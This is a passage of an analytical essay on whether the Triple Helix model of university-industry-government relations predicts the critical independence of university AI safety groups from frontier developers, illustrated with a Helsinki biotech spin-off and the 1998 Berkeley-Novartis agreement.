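# When university AI safety research stays independent of the developers it works with: what the Triple Helix balance argument predicts

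## The Triple Helix model and what academic independence means

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers do technical work, such as testing whether a model will help a user build a weapon, examining the computations behind its answers, or looking for training methods that keep it well behaved when nobody is monitoring it. Others work on laws, standards and oversight. Many safety researchers work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of the rest work in universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes.

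Training a frontier model costs far more than a university can spend, so a university group that wants to study the safety of one usually depends on the company that built it for access, funding, or the time of staff who know the system. If the group then finds that the model is unsafe, it has to report this about a company whose help it will want again.

Developers can help university researchers in several ways, and what the company could later withhold depends on the kind of help. A developer can give a grant, which pays for students and computing until it runs out. It can also let outside researchers study a model, with access ranging from free credits for the public product to the model's internal workings, and it can end that access in a day. Company and university researchers can write papers together, which then need the agreement of authors on both sides. One person can hold posts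 at both the company and the university. A research group can also turn its project into a spin-off company, which may end up selling to developers.

Universities were making arrangements like these with other industries long before AI companies existed. One widely used theory of them is the Triple Helix, which explains innovation by the interaction of universities, industry and government. Its central claim is that the three do best when their activities overlap while each keeps its own role. It is an open question whether this claim carries over to AI safety groups, because the model was developed to explain where new technologies and new firms come from, not when a professor is free to criticise a sponsor.

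### Where the model came from

Henry Etzkowitz, an American sociologist, arrived at the model by studying the history of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). New England was losing its old industries in the early twentieth century, and from the late 1920s the region's governors brought business, academic and political leaders together to discuss what to do. MIT's president, Karl Compton, proposed building new firms out of university research. The New England effort also produced the venture capital firm, which invests in young companies. *Theorizing the Triple Helix model* (Cai and Etzkowitz, 2020) traces the idea of three-way interaction to Compton's letters, which Etzkowitz read in the MIT archives.

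Loet Leydesdorff, of the University of Amsterdam, came from evolutionary economics, which treats markets as a force that selects among technologies. He thought existing models included too few interacting forces. Two forces that adapt to each other can settle into a stable path, whereas three keep disturbing one another. In *The Triple Helix, Quadruple Helix, ..., and an N-tuple of Helices*, Leydesdorff (2010) recalls that when Etzkowitz suggested a joint project on university–industry relations, he answered, "Two is not complex enough for me." Leydesdorff dates the name "Triple Helix" to their emails of November 1994, after a workshop in Sweden, but Cai and Etzkowitz say Etzkowitz already had the label when Leydesdorff asked him for a workshop topic at a sociology congress that year.

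Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff's first joint paper, *The Triple Helix* (1995), was a call for contributions to a workshop and consists largely of questions. They observed that policy programmes usually call for more collaboration, but they expected a complex system to keep producing differences. They asked how these two tendencies balance and which actors do the balancing. They also reported a concern that new dependencies might cause universities to lose their autonomous and cultural functions. The harm they named was to the economy in the longer term, for instance through the skills of the workforce, and they did not mention any loss of criticism.

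### Three configurations and the balance argument

Five years later Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff (2000), in *The Dynamics of Innovation*, sorted the possible relations among university, industry and government into three configurations.

In the statist configuration, the state contains universities and industry and directs relations between them. In the Soviet Union, the strong case, universities mostly taught, specialised institutes did the research, and an institute with a useful result could not simply take it to a factory. According to Etzkowitz (2008), in *The Triple Helix*, the central planning agency had to decide first, and the wait often blocked the transfer. He allows that state direction can achieve a great deal when the goal is clear and the resources are large, and gives the American atomic bomb project as an example. But according to the 2000 paper, most observers regard state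 direction as a failure as a general route to innovation, because it left too little room for initiatives from below.

In the laissez-faire configuration, strong boundaries separate universities, firms and government. The United States is the usual example, though Etzkowitz thinks the three were always more entangled there in practice than Americans believed. Universities supply publications and graduates, firms work out for themselves what is useful, and government steps in where markets fail. When they need each other, they prefer to work through an intermediary. For many years, an independent nonprofit called the Research Corporation searched American universities for patentable work and arranged its transfer to companies, so that professors and firms did not have to deal with each other directly.

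Both authors see most countries moving towards the overlapping configuration, in which each institution takes on some of the others' work and hybrid organisations form between them. Etzkowitz's original case was New England. A later case is the Brazilian incubator, a facility that houses and trains new firms. Brazilian universities started incubators despite complaints that they were privatising themselves. A municipal government then paid for a building, industry associations opened their own incubators, and one nongovernmental organisation worked with a university to teach people from poor neighbourhoods to run cooperatives.

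Universities, industry and government can overlap without merging because each keeps its main job. A university may help to found companies, but in Etzkowitz's account its core mission is still to preserve and transmit knowledge. *The Transformation Of University-industry-government Relations* (Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz, 2001) describes the result as "relatively autonomous yet interdependent spheres".

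The balance argument follows from this. An innovation system needs integration, meaning joint projects, shared staff, shared money and mixed organisations. It also needs differentiation, meaning that universities, companies and governments each keep their own mission, rules and standards of success. Without enough integration, discoveries stay in the journals and industry's problems never reach the laboratory. If there is too little differentiation, the partners become alike, and a university that thinks just as a company does has little to offer the company. Lawton Smith and Leydesdorff, in *The Triple Helix in the context of global change*, see a lasting trade-off between the two, because each partner keeps developing its own mission while it cooperates. In the view of Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff (2000), the tensions between the parts keep the system moving, and resolving them would slow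 it down.

In this literature, "balance" can also mean equal strength among the three partners. Cai and Etzkowitz call the overlapping configuration the "balanced model", though they concede that it hardly exists in pure form, and they warn that large inequalities of strength can wear down even a very successful system. Their example is Silicon Valley, where the private sector is rich but the public sector is too weak to maintain the schools and colleges that firms rely on for talent. Equal strength is different from separate standards, since three equally strong partners could still grow alike and a poor university could still hold firmly to its own rules.

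The same article reports that some critics call the model a recommendation in the guise of a theory. Others object that people apply it to every kind of country and region, which makes it hard to know how its application should differ between them. These criticisms have merit when the model is used to make predictions, because almost any partnership that turned out well will look balanced afterwards. The balance argument is therefore worth testing only if someone defines balance beforehand.

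### Institutions or functions

The two founders of the Triple Helix model never quite held the same theory. Etzkowitz's version describes institutions (universities, firms and government bodies) and the contracts, exchanges and joint organisations that connect them. Leydesdorff's describes three functions: making knowledge, making wealth and setting rules. They stopped writing together after their papers of the early 2000s because, Leydesdorff explains, readers could confuse the two models. He calls his own diagram almost the opposite of the one in their joint paper, where three circles overlap in the middle and the hybrid organisations sit in the overlap. In his diagram the middle may be empty, and the three functions coordinate by adjusting to one another over time.

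Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Mutual Information of University-Industry-Government Relations*, points out that the functions do not correspond exactly to the institutions. A company laboratory can produce knowledge, and a university with a patent office also works to produce wealth. The standard each function applies separates it from the others. In Leydesdorff's examples, a scholar cannot offer a personal preference as an argument, and nobody can pay a judge to change a verdict without corrupting the court.

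The choice of version changes what an observer would examine in a safety group. If a developer pays for a university laboratory, an observer using Etzkowitz's version would ask who employs the researchers, who owns the results and what the contract permits, while one using Leydesdorff's would ask what standard determines which results the laboratory releases. If the researchers drop a finding because it would embarrass a customer, a commercial standard has replaced a scholarly one, even though their employer and the university's statutes have not changed. Conversely, a safety team inside a company may hold its papers to strict scholarly standards.

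Leydesdorff's version also lends itself to measurement. He and a colleague used coauthorship records to show that collaboration between universities and industry in Japan had declined over two decades, despite government policies to encourage it. Leydesdorff concludes that the model does not predict ever closer relations.

### Critical independence

Neither version contains a definition of the freedom that a safety group needs, so it has to come from outside the model. Call a research group critically independent of a partner if it can do four things:

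1. Choose the question. The group decides what to study, including matters that the partner would sooner leave alone.
2. Get the evidence. It can obtain the data, records or model access that the question requires, and the partner does not get to pick out the convenient parts.
3. Publish unwelcome findings. The partner has no veto, and cannot delay a paper until it no longer matters.
4. Carry on afterwards. Once the findings are out, the group still has the money, access and people to do its next study.

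A group can have some of these abilities without the others. A contract may guarantee researchers the freedom to publish while they see only the data that the company selected. Researchers who are formally free to choose their topic may still avoid an awkward one in the year their grant is up for renewal. The ability to carry on after publishing something unwelcome is the hardest of the four to observe, because someone has to publish it first. A group that has never criticised its partner may be timid or may have found nothing to criticise, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

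In the Triple Helix model, independence means that a university keeps its own role as an institution. Etzkowitz writes mainly about the "entrepreneurial university", which adds economic development to teaching and research. In *The Evolution of The Entrepreneurial University* (2004), he counts independence among the principles of such a university and explains it as not being "a dependent creature of another institutional sphere". In his 2008 book, he elaborates that neither government nor industry controls the university and that it sets its own strategic direction. Independence in this sense does not settle what a laboratory may publish about a sponsor.

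Criticism comes up in these texts but is never central. Etzkowitz says that the entrepreneurial university keeps its traditional critical functions, and that students and a minority of the faculty usually exercise them. The targets he lists are mostly the university's own conduct, such as its treatment of workers and its commercial activities, with "other aspects of society" added at the end. *The future of the university and the university of the future* (Etzkowitz, Webster and colleagues, 2000) reports that some critics fear an interest in money will make the university lose its role as "independent critic of society". The paper answers that the existing academic missions stay in place and that the movement towards entrepreneurial universities is exceptionally strong. The strength of the movement indicates what universities are likely to become, but it is not evidence that the critics are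 wrong about the loss of this role.

The Triple Helix model treats disagreement more favourably than criticism. When people from universities, companies and government meet to plan, Leydesdorff and Etzkowitz expect them to differ and do not require consensus, because differences of perspective lead to creative results. Their example is a discussion group in Rio de Janeiro whose members turned a plan for an ordinary branch campus into a doctoral programme with a business incubator attached. A safety finding is a different kind of disagreement. If a group reports that a system should not go on sale, the report may delay the sale without benefiting the company.

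Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff describe an older struggle that comes close to the four tests. In the late nineteenth century, American industrialists gave fortunes to found and enlarge universities, and many academics feared that the donors would claim the right to hire and fire professors and to decide which topics were acceptable. The physicist Henry Rowland responded with a doctrine of pure research, which held that any interference by outside interests harms science. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff treat the doctrine as an ideology that was useful for protecting science while it was a fragile institution, but that poorly described how scientists actually worked. They may be right, but the academics' fears were still about choosing the question and keeping one's job after giving offence.

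A university can therefore satisfy the model's idea of independence while a group inside it lacks critical independence. A rich, self-governing university that no single company can dictate to may still house a laboratory whose sponsor can delay its papers. Conversely, a small group that relies on one developer for everything might publish a damaging result and survive. Inferring a research group's freedom from its institution's role therefore requires a further step. The Triple Helix texts, including a later "field theory" that gives each institution a protected core and a surrounding space for mixed work, do not contain this inference, but they imply five conditions under which it might hold.

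## What the balance argument predicts about independence

The five conditions come from scattered passages by Etzkowitz and others, and nobody in the Triple Helix literature lists them together. The conditions concern a university's independence. Some apply to a laboratory's freedom to criticise with little adaptation, but others require something different when applied to it.

### A separate core

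Etzkowitz thinks field theory, with its protected core and surrounding field for mixed work, can show when an institution is in danger of losing its identity. One of his examples is the endowment, which universities place in separate entities run on financial principles. They have kept technology transfer (getting research results into commercial use) inside the core because they see it as an extension of research and teaching. Etzkowitz gives no rule for deciding which activities belong in the core, but recommends "careful balancing and willingness to experiment".

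The cored model, a later elaboration of field theory, is stricter. It defines the core as the part of an institution that has stable characteristics of its own and no hybrid components. The fields have to overlap for the institutions to work together, but the cores have to stay apart. The main case is China, where universities have owned companies outright. Peking University's Founder Group, which began in 1986 with a professor's inventions in computer typesetting, became the example for others to copy. Some of these companies grew larger than the universities that owned them. According to the cored model, ownership puts one side in charge and makes the other dependent, so the two no longer interact as equals. Ownership matters even if somebody else runs the company from day to day.

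In the Chinese case, the university owns the company. The worry about a safety group is the reverse, that a developer might own the laboratory, employ its researchers, or hold a committee seat that lets it decide what they study. The first condition for independence is that the developer does none of these things. The texts support this condition fairly well for a university as a whole, but they don't settle whether a given laboratory belongs to the university's core or to its field. A laboratory that a company pays for through a joint centre might belong to the field even if everyone in it is a professor.

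### Mixed support

Etzkowitz expects a university to become more independent if it can balance its own income with support from industry and from national, regional and local government. He was arguing against resource dependency theory, which holds that an organisation becomes subordinate to whoever supplies what it needs. If universities can bargain with companies as equals and protect basic interests such as the ability to publish, he argued, dependence only partly explains their behaviour. His research did not test this expectation. It drew on more than 150 interviews at eight American universities to study how scientists came to accept commercial work, and did not compare universities that had one main funder with those that had several.

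The balance argument extends easily from a university to a single research group when the support is money. A group that gets a tenth of its budget from a developer can carry on without it, but a group that gets nine tenths cannot. Access is harder to diversify, because even a group with a dozen funders can get a company's internal records only from that company. Mixed support therefore has to be judged separately for each thing the group cannot work without.

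The kind of funder matters as well as the number. Etzkowitz's list combines industry, government and the university itself, which are unlikely to all object to the same result. Five developers that each fund a grant might all dislike a finding that their products share a flaw, even though the grants would look diverse in a budget.

### An active third party

Etzkowitz states that pairs of institutions without a mediating third "tend toward conflictual relations". He takes the reasoning from Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who wrote around 1900 about how groups of three differ from groups of two. In Etzkowitz's summary, two parties can get stuck in excessive conflict, which ends in something like divorce, or in excessive agreement, which he compares to love. A more dispassionate third party can keep them from quarrelling or identifying with each other too much.

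Excessive agreement is probably a greater danger to critical independence than conflict. Researchers who have worked beside a company's staff for years may come to share the company's view of what is normal. The company then doesn't need to forbid anything, and the group's silence leaves no written record, as a quarrel would.

The text supports the claim that a third party can mediate, but not that it will want bad news published. Etzkowitz gives the role of Simmel's *tertius gaudens*, the third who benefits, to the university, industry or government as an instigator of innovation. A government that hopes for a national AI industry may benefit most when a partnership runs smoothly and quietly. Etzkowitz cites studies by Rosalba Casas and her group in Mexico, who found that universities and firms there dealt with each other mainly through their links to government, but this shows only that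 government was active, not that it protected criticism. Protecting criticism requires somebody outside the pair who can supply money or evidence, or enforce the terms, and who also has a reason to want unwelcome findings to come out. This condition is narrower than the one in the text.

### Joint work outside the core

Field theory places joint activity in the field, where hybrid organisations form. In the cored model, Stanford University is in the core of its sphere, while the start-ups that came out of it are in the field. A spin-off counts as outside because it is independent of the university that produced it, while a Chinese university-run enterprise counts as inside because the university still owns it.

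Applied to a safety group, the balance argument suggests that a joint project with a developer should have its own body and contract. The company's conditions would then bind only that body, and colleagues elsewhere in the university could keep criticising the company.

This arrangement protects the university better than it protects the finding. A safety group often learns awkward facts through the joint work, because that is where it gets access to the model. Moving the joint work to a separate body also moves the evidence out of the university, where academic protections are strongest. The condition could help a group carry on after a dispute while making it harder to publish what caused the dispute. This problem falls outside the concerns of the Triple Helix texts, since a new firm that keeps its results private may still be a successful innovation.

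### Mutual need

Etzkowitz considers reciprocity and equal contribution crucial. If one partner contributes too little, a gap may open in the innovation process, and if it contributes more than its share, the others may increase their efforts. According to field theory, no institution should be too strong. Too much government produces the statist configuration, and too little interaction produces the laissez-faire one. In the cored model, each institution has some functions that only it can perform, and the others seek it out because they need those functions.

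None of these texts gives a threshold for "too strong". Etzkowitz says that university, industry and government are rarely equal and one of them usually drives the others, so inequality alone cannot count as failure.

The balance argument implies that a company that needs a safety group will put up with bad news to keep it. Whether that holds depends on why the company needs the group. If it wants people who can find flaws in a model before criminals do, bad news is part of the service it is paying for. If it wants the reputation that comes with an outside endorsement, the group has bargaining power only until it refuses to endorse, because the company then has no reason to stay. The texts measure contributions to innovation, which both sides want more of, and do not cover contributions that one side would prefer not to receive.

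### A formula from the physics of electric charge

The cored model also borrows a formula:

E = kQ/r²

In physics, Q is the size of an electric charge, r is the distance from it, k is a constant, and E is the strength of the field at that distance, meaning the force on one unit of charge placed there. The field doubles if the charge doubles and falls to a quarter if the distance doubles. In the Triple Helix, Q would be the strength of an institution, r its distance from a partner, and E its influence on that partner. Under the cored model, someone who found the best values of Q and r could in theory work out the best value of E.

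Nobody has measured Q or r for a university, and it is unclear what the units would be. Physicists accept the square in the formula because experiments support it, but no experiment shows that a company's influence over a laboratory falls to a quarter, rather than a half or a tenth, when the "distance" between them doubles. E keeps rising as Q rises and keeps falling as r rises, so the formula has no best value and the idea of balance has to come from somewhere else. In his own version, Etzkowitz writes only that the total intensity is some unspecified function of the three separate intensities. Both versions are analogies for the reasonable idea that a strong institution affects even distant partners, and neither can be used to score a case.

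### Leydesdorff's indicator

Leydesdorff makes a much more serious attempt at measurement, using entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If a question has possible answers with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer never varies.

Take a large set of scientific papers and ask three yes/no questions about each one: whether it lists a university address (u), an industry address (i) and a government address (g). H(u) is the uncertainty about the first answer, H(ui) the uncertainty about the first two answers taken together, and H(uig) the uncertainty about all three. Leydesdorff combines them as follows:

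T = H(u) + H(i) + H(g) − H(ui) − H(ug) − H(ig) + H(uig)

Three invented cases show how T behaves. In each case, every answer is "yes" half the time, so the first three terms add up to 3 bits.

| Case | Single terms | Pairs | All three | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three answers are independent | 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 | 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 |
| The three answers are always the same | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 3 − 3 + 1 = +1 |
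| u and i are independent, and g is "yes" only when they differ | 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 | 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 |

In the last case, any two of the answers are unrelated to each other, but together they determine the third. Leydesdorff reads a negative T as synergy. This appeals to believers in the balance argument because independent answers look like differentiation without integration, and identical answers look like integration without differentiation. When T is negative, no institution is copying another, but their answers are still related as a group.

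Leydesdorff and Park (2014), in *Can Synergy in Triple-Helix Relations be Quantified?*, compare this to a child who asks both parents the same question. If the parents answer consistently, one answer helps the child predict the other. The marriage coordinates their answers, but the child cannot observe it directly.

Leydesdorff used keywords to sort the author addresses in the 2000 *Science Citation Index*, a large database of scientific papers. "UNIV" marked a university, "CORP" or "LTD" a company, and "HOSP" or "NATL" a public body. For the 676,511 papers with at least one such label, T was −77 thousandths of a bit. It was −92 for Japan, −74 for the United States and −43 for Germany.

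These scores depend heavily on how institutions are classified. Using 2011 data, Leydesdorff and Park report −19.4 thousandths for China if the Chinese Academy of Sciences counts as a university and −36.0 if it counts as government. In the first case China resembles Germany and South Korea, and in the second it falls between Russia and the United Kingdom.

The way the sample is built matters even more, because it leaves out papers with none of the three labels. Suppose three fair coins decide which labels each paper gets, and papers with no label are removed. The seven remaining combinations are equally likely, and T comes to about −88 thousandths of a bit even though the coins are unrelated. If the coins are weighted so that the remaining papers have the same shares of university, industry and government addresses as Leydesdorff's worldwide set, T comes to about −79, compared with his published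 figure of −77. A score of that size is therefore no evidence of synergy unless someone first works out what unrelated addresses would produce.

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who worked on information theory, raised a different objection, described here from the replies of the indicator's defenders. T can be negative, but Shannon's information cannot, so T is not information in Shannon's sense. Krippendorff had defined another measure for what a three-way interaction adds beyond the three pairs, and it is always positive. Leydesdorff, Park and Lengyel (2012), in *A Routine for Measuring Synergy in University-Industry-Government Relations*, accept the point about Shannon and use Krippendorff's later work to reinterpret T. They read T as the difference between the redundancy that arises when three parties communicate in loops and the information that their interaction generates.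 A negative T then means a surplus of redundancy, which they regard as synergy.

The reply gives T a consistent meaning, but Leydesdorff and colleagues admit that the interpretation "remains a bit elusive", because the loops that are supposed to produce the redundancy are hypothetical and nobody can observe them directly. They also say that tests of statistical significance for such measures are still poorly developed.

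Critical independence depends partly on what does not get into print, but T describes only who appears together in print. Even a perfect version of T therefore could not show whether a professor can publish bad news. Two university laboratories that each wrote fifty papers with a developer would have the same address lines, and so the same T, even if one laboratory's developer read every draft and removed the embarrassing paragraphs while the other's never asked to see a draft. T would also miss any paper the developer stopped altogether, because that paper would never enter the database.

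### Conflict of interest as a resource

The Triple Helix model conflicts most with the needs of criticism over people with two loyalties. Etzkowitz accepts that holding posts in two organisations may affect a person's financial interests and even their scientific judgement. But he also thinks it helps technology to move and gives people ideas, and he writes that in his model conflict of interest turns into "confluence of interest". His example is a Newcastle University scheme that hired experienced entrepreneurs as half-time professors, who would run research groups while staying seriously involved in their firms and would show regular professors how to do the same. He suggests that conflicts of interest in a rigid institution may be a good sign, because they show that something is changing.

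This is plausible for innovation. Someone who knows both the laboratory and the market can see uses for a result that a pure academic would miss, and the harm done by some favouritism may be small compared with the value of a new product. But if a half-time professor gets the other half of their salary from a company and finds a dangerous fault in its product, their two loyalties conflict. Combining the roles produces nothing new in this case, and it tempts the professor to delay acting on the fault.

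Etzkowitz discusses how people with two affiliations can guard against conflicts of interest by declaring both and withdrawing from decisions in which the two organisations compete. He warns against taking these safeguards too far and points to biotechnology journals, whose editors let academics with company ties review papers because there would otherwise be too few reviewers. AI safety has a similar shortage, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. A group that excluded them all would be independent but badly informed. However, declaring a conflict tells readers about it without making the conflicted person more likely to report a fault.

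Most of the scientists Etzkowitz interviewed favoured open communication, but a significant minority would temporarily withhold results to secure a patent. He treats this as a change in the norms of science, not as misconduct, and notes that the delay need not be long. A delay of a few months does little harm to an invention, but it could make a warning useless if the product goes on sale in the meantime.

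### Critics, and a potato laboratory in Helsinki

In 1999, the sociologist of science Terry Shinn questioned whether the Triple Helix was a theory at all. He thought Etzkowitz's project had produced interesting data, but he thought it was unclear whether it would develop well-defined parts that could describe and explain things or remain an evocative metaphor. Shinn and others also noticed that its language closely resembled that of government technology policy. In *The Triple Helix and New Production of Knowledge: Prepackaged Thinking on Science and Technology* (2002), Shinn used citations and internet searches to examine who was reading the work and where.

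Leydesdorff's work amounts to a reply to Shinn's objection, because he uses the indicator to test whether a country has an innovation system instead of assuming that it does. By his measurements, the Netherlands has a national system, whereas in Germany the synergy lies in the federal states, and Hungary's old national system has broken up into three regional ones. These results could have come out differently, so the indicator provides a test that a metaphor can't. But the results are subject to the indicator's problems, and because they concern only synergy, Shinn's objection still applies to any claim about independence.

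Tuunainen (2002), in *Reconsidering the Mode 2 and the Triple Helix*, criticises the model from the opposite direction by following one research group from beginning to end. The group worked on plant biotechnology at the University of Helsinki from 1990. Viruses can destroy up to 80% of a potato crop, and the group wanted to understand how some potatoes resist them and to breed a resistant one. It first tried using genes from a wild potato, which produced knowledge but no usable plant. It then inserted a gene from the virus into a Finnish variety called Pito, and this worked. The group filed a patent in 1993, at the suggestion of a university licensing office and, in the leader's words, "in a half-humorous vein".

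The group then turned towards business to get government money. When it ran short of funds in 1997, it went from the Academy of Finland, which supported academic research, to the national technology agency, Tekes, which would pay only if companies took part. A Finnish plant-breeding organisation declined because it considered the market too small and its clients, who sold seed potatoes, had little interest in a plant so healthy that farmers would need to buy new seed less often. A Danish company joined but gave up genetically modified potatoes in 1999, when much of the European public had turned against such crops.

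In 1998 the group had founded its own company with capital from another state fund, Sitra. The professor who led the group and three of her doctoral students became shareholders and kept their university positions, and for a time the company and the academic projects shared a laboratory. Administrators believed that the professor was neglecting her teaching and asked her to account for her hours. She thought she had done her duties very well and that the company was a private matter. The group and the administrators also fought over who owned the patents and whether the group could take away equipment bought with public research grants. In late 1999 the university separated the company from the academic projects and stopped people from holding roles in both. By the end of 2000 the academic projects were over, and the professor later left for a large company in the United States.

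Tuunainen concludes that a mixture of research group and company is probably a passing phase, at least in a traditional public university. He also concludes that the model presents such mixtures too optimistically. He objects in particular to Etzkowitz's view that such conflicts are symptoms of a transition and will disappear once the new type of university is established.

In *Intermediation in intermediation*, a defence from within the Triple Helix literature, Reich-Graefe argues that the hybrid failed because it never existed as an organisation. The university and the company each had a legal form, but their collaboration had no legal body, decision procedure or representative, so each side defended its own interests until nothing was left of the collaboration. He says the state agencies should have paid for a jointly owned research centre from the beginning. The centre would have owned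 the discoveries, licensed them to companies for a fee, and let the university use them free for academic research.

Reich-Graefe may well be right that a proper contract would have prevented some of the quarrels, but nobody tried the centre he proposed, so his argument rests on a guess. His terms also show how much a design that suits innovation can differ from one that suits criticism. The university would keep its free licence only while its research did not compete with the centre's work or impede its commercialisation. On a literal reading, a study that found the potato unsafe would break those terms.

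The Helsinki case provides little direct evidence about critical independence, because the group had no damaging finding that a partner wanted to suppress. It is more useful as a warning about method, because someone who knows how the case ended can find a version of balance that fits. The balance argument can explain the failure by too little separation, since the company and the research group shared a laboratory and staff. But it can equally explain the failure by too much separation, since the group fell apart within about a year after the university separated them, and the professor complained that the separation had cut the link between research and its use. The group also had an active third party, the state, which pressed it to become more commercial.

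### Scoring a case before looking at its outcome

The remedy is to score the conditions from the terms of the arrangement before looking at what happened. The terms are those in place when the work began: the contract, the sources of money and access, the researchers' employers, the committee members, and the powers of any outside body. Each condition counts as met, partly met or not met, or as unknown if the terms are not public. If the partners change the terms midway, the new terms get a separate score.

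Each condition should also protect some abilities more than others. The pairings below are inferences, because the Triple Helix texts do not discuss these abilities.

| Condition | Met if the terms show that | Ability it should mainly protect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core | The partner does not own the group, employ its researchers or control its decisions | Choosing the question, publishing |
| Mixed support | The group could replace the partner's money and access, or work without them | Carrying on afterwards |
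| Active third party | An outside body can supply evidence or money, or enforce the terms, and has reason to want bad news out | Getting the evidence |
| Joint work outside the core | Shared projects have their own body and contract, which do not bind the rest of the group | Carrying on afterwards |
| Mutual need | The partner would lose something it values if the group left, even after criticism | Getting the evidence, carrying on afterwards |

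Independence has to be judged by what the research group did: which questions it asked, what evidence it obtained, what it published, and whether it was still working on the subject later. Judging it by the contract terms would make the test circular. If a contract gives a company a veto over publication, the first condition fails, and predicting that unwelcome findings will not appear almost repeats that fact. Cases are more informative when the terms allowed either result, such as when a company had no formal power over publication but could have declined to renew the grant.

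A group that met all five conditions but kept quiet about a serious finding would count against the argument, as would a group that met almost none but published such a finding and prospered. The argument predicts less about a group that meets two or three, because no text ranks the conditions or explains whether one can make up for another. The conditions count equally, because choosing weights after seeing the results would bring back the hindsight that the rule is meant to exclude.

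Even with the rule, a scorer who knows how a partnership ended may let that affect how they read the contract. This is a particular risk with the best-known partnerships, which are well known because of how they ended. Writing down the contract term behind each score at least lets a reader dispute the score. Many partnerships also never produce a finding that the company dislikes, and these cannot count for or against the argument, however well they score.

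## Novartis and a Berkeley department, 1998–2003

In November 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, signed an agreement with Novartis, a Swiss company that sold drugs, farm chemicals and genetically modified seed. Novartis would pay the Department of Plant and Microbial Biology $25 million over five years, and all but two or three of the department's professors took part. Triple Helix papers often use examples from biotechnology, so the model should apply to this case. The case is also easier to assess than most partnerships because the main terms were public early on and outside researchers later studied the results.

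### Why the department wanted a company

Todd La Porte, a political scientist, chaired the research committee of Berkeley's academic senate, through which professors share in running the university. In a talk to a workshop on the chemical sciences, *Diluting Public Patrimony or Inventive Response to Increasing Knowledge Asymmetries* (La Porte, 1999), he explained how the agreement came about. State support had fallen from 60% of the university's resources to about 30%, and the department was short of laboratory space and data. Four or five companies held much of the basic information about crop genes and kept it secret. Several students had finished their dissertations and then heard from a company that it had known the result for two years.

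AI safety researchers who need a frontier model are in a similar position.

Gordon Rausser, an economist and the dean of the College of Natural Resources, which contained the department, invited five companies to bid. The college rejected four American bids as predatory and chose Novartis. Novartis had bid partly because it was starting a research institute in California to build up its basic work on plant genes. In *Novartis*, a Stanford business school case, Eaton (2004) writes that the arrangement required a great deal of trust from the company.

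### The terms

Novartis paid $5 million a year. About a third went to overhead, such as renovations and support for graduate programmes, which left about $3.3 million for research. Individual professors received between $75,000 and $200,000.

La Porte expected Novartis's contribution to reach 30% of the department's total budget. Paul Gray, Berkeley's provost, later put it at 27%, but of the sponsored research budget only, in a written reply to *Chronicle of Higher Education* reporter Blumenstyk (2004). By either measure, most of the money came from elsewhere, though La Porte considered Novartis the biggest single source.

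A committee of three professors from the department and two Novartis executives divided the research money. Rausser had originally specified that the company would have no oversight of these funds, so the two seats were a concession. A second committee, with three voting members from each side, oversaw the overall relationship. The academic senate insisted that one of the university's three be a professor with no connection to the deal.

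In return, Novartis got the first right to negotiate licences on a share of the department's discoveries. The university kept the patents and could refuse an offer below market value. The Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight* put the share at 30% to 40% at the signing, while *Berkeley-Novartis Agreement*, by the dean, Gordon Rausser, gives 30% for the first year. The figures vary because the share was not fixed. According to *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage* (Rudy and Ten Eyck, 2006), it matched the proportion of the department's research funding that came from Novartis. The right also covered discoveries that Novartis had not paid for, unless another funder had excluded them.

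In its published summary of the agreement, the university promised that professors would be free to publish. Novartis could first hold a paper for 30 days to look for anything worth patenting. Rudy and Ten Eyck report that if it found something, it could extend the delay to 90 days. The academic senate's list of questions mentions a delay of up to 120 days, which would be consistent if the 90 days were added to the first 30. None of these accounts mentions a power to block publication entirely.

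Researchers could use Novartis's database of crop genes if they kept the data confidential. The company also promised a $3 million building near the campus where researchers could work with the data, but the building never opened. Either side could end the agreement with a year's notice. La Porte thought it naive to rely on this as a protection, because a department could not easily leave a partner of that size, especially when its graduate students expected four years of support.

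### The scores and the prediction

| Condition | What the terms show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core | Novartis did not own the department or employ its professors, but its executives held two of the five seats on the committee that divided the money | Partly met |
| Mixed support | About 70% of the money came from other sources, but only a few companies had the crop data | Partly met |
| Active third party | No outside body had power over the agreement or the job of looking for problems | Not met |
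| Joint work outside the core | The agreement covered nearly the whole department, and the licensing right extended to work that others had paid for | Not met |
| Mutual need | Novartis wanted discoveries and help with its new institute, but could leave with a year's notice | Partly met |

Some of these scores are open to dispute. Three professors can outvote two executives, so a more lenient scorer would count the separate core as met. The academic senate watched the agreement closely and had reason to want problems exposed, but it was part of the university and could not enforce the contract. State legislators also took an interest, and in 2000 an aide to Senator Tom Hayden drew attention to the company's two seats (Daily Bruin, 2000), but the work had begun well before then.

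The fourth condition is more contentious, because Berkeley had a reason to sign up a whole department. Its staff newspaper argued that professors under contract to competing companies cannot talk freely to one another, and that sharing one sponsor removes the problem. La Porte preferred several sponsors because they "check each other" and none is large enough to have much influence. Both arguments are plausible, but the newspaper's is about making discoveries, and only La Porte's addresses discoveries that a sponsor would dislike.

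The balance argument predicts weak critical independence in this case, because no condition was fully met and two were not met at all. It predicts that the department would have had the most trouble getting evidence that Novartis wanted to withhold and continuing its work after a dispute. Its choice of questions and freedom to publish would have suffered less, because they depend mainly on the separate core.

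### The Michigan State review

The academic senate decided to treat the agreement as an experiment and to neither approve nor condemn it for five years. It held a competition for an outside team to study the deal and paid the winner, a group from Michigan State University led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch. According to the Institute for Food and Agricultural Standards (2004), which Busch directed, the group planned to assess the deal's effects on the department, Berkeley and research universities generally. Ten researchers worked on the review for more than two years.

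They and their colleagues interviewed 85 people, including 45 professors, 16 administrators and three people from Novartis, and studied documents and press coverage. They also compared the department's funding with that of another biology department at Berkeley and a plant biology department at Michigan State. Only 11 of the 85 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, whose careers a delayed paper could hurt most. Interviews are also a poor way to detect topics that people avoided, because a professor who dropped a question may not remember choosing to.

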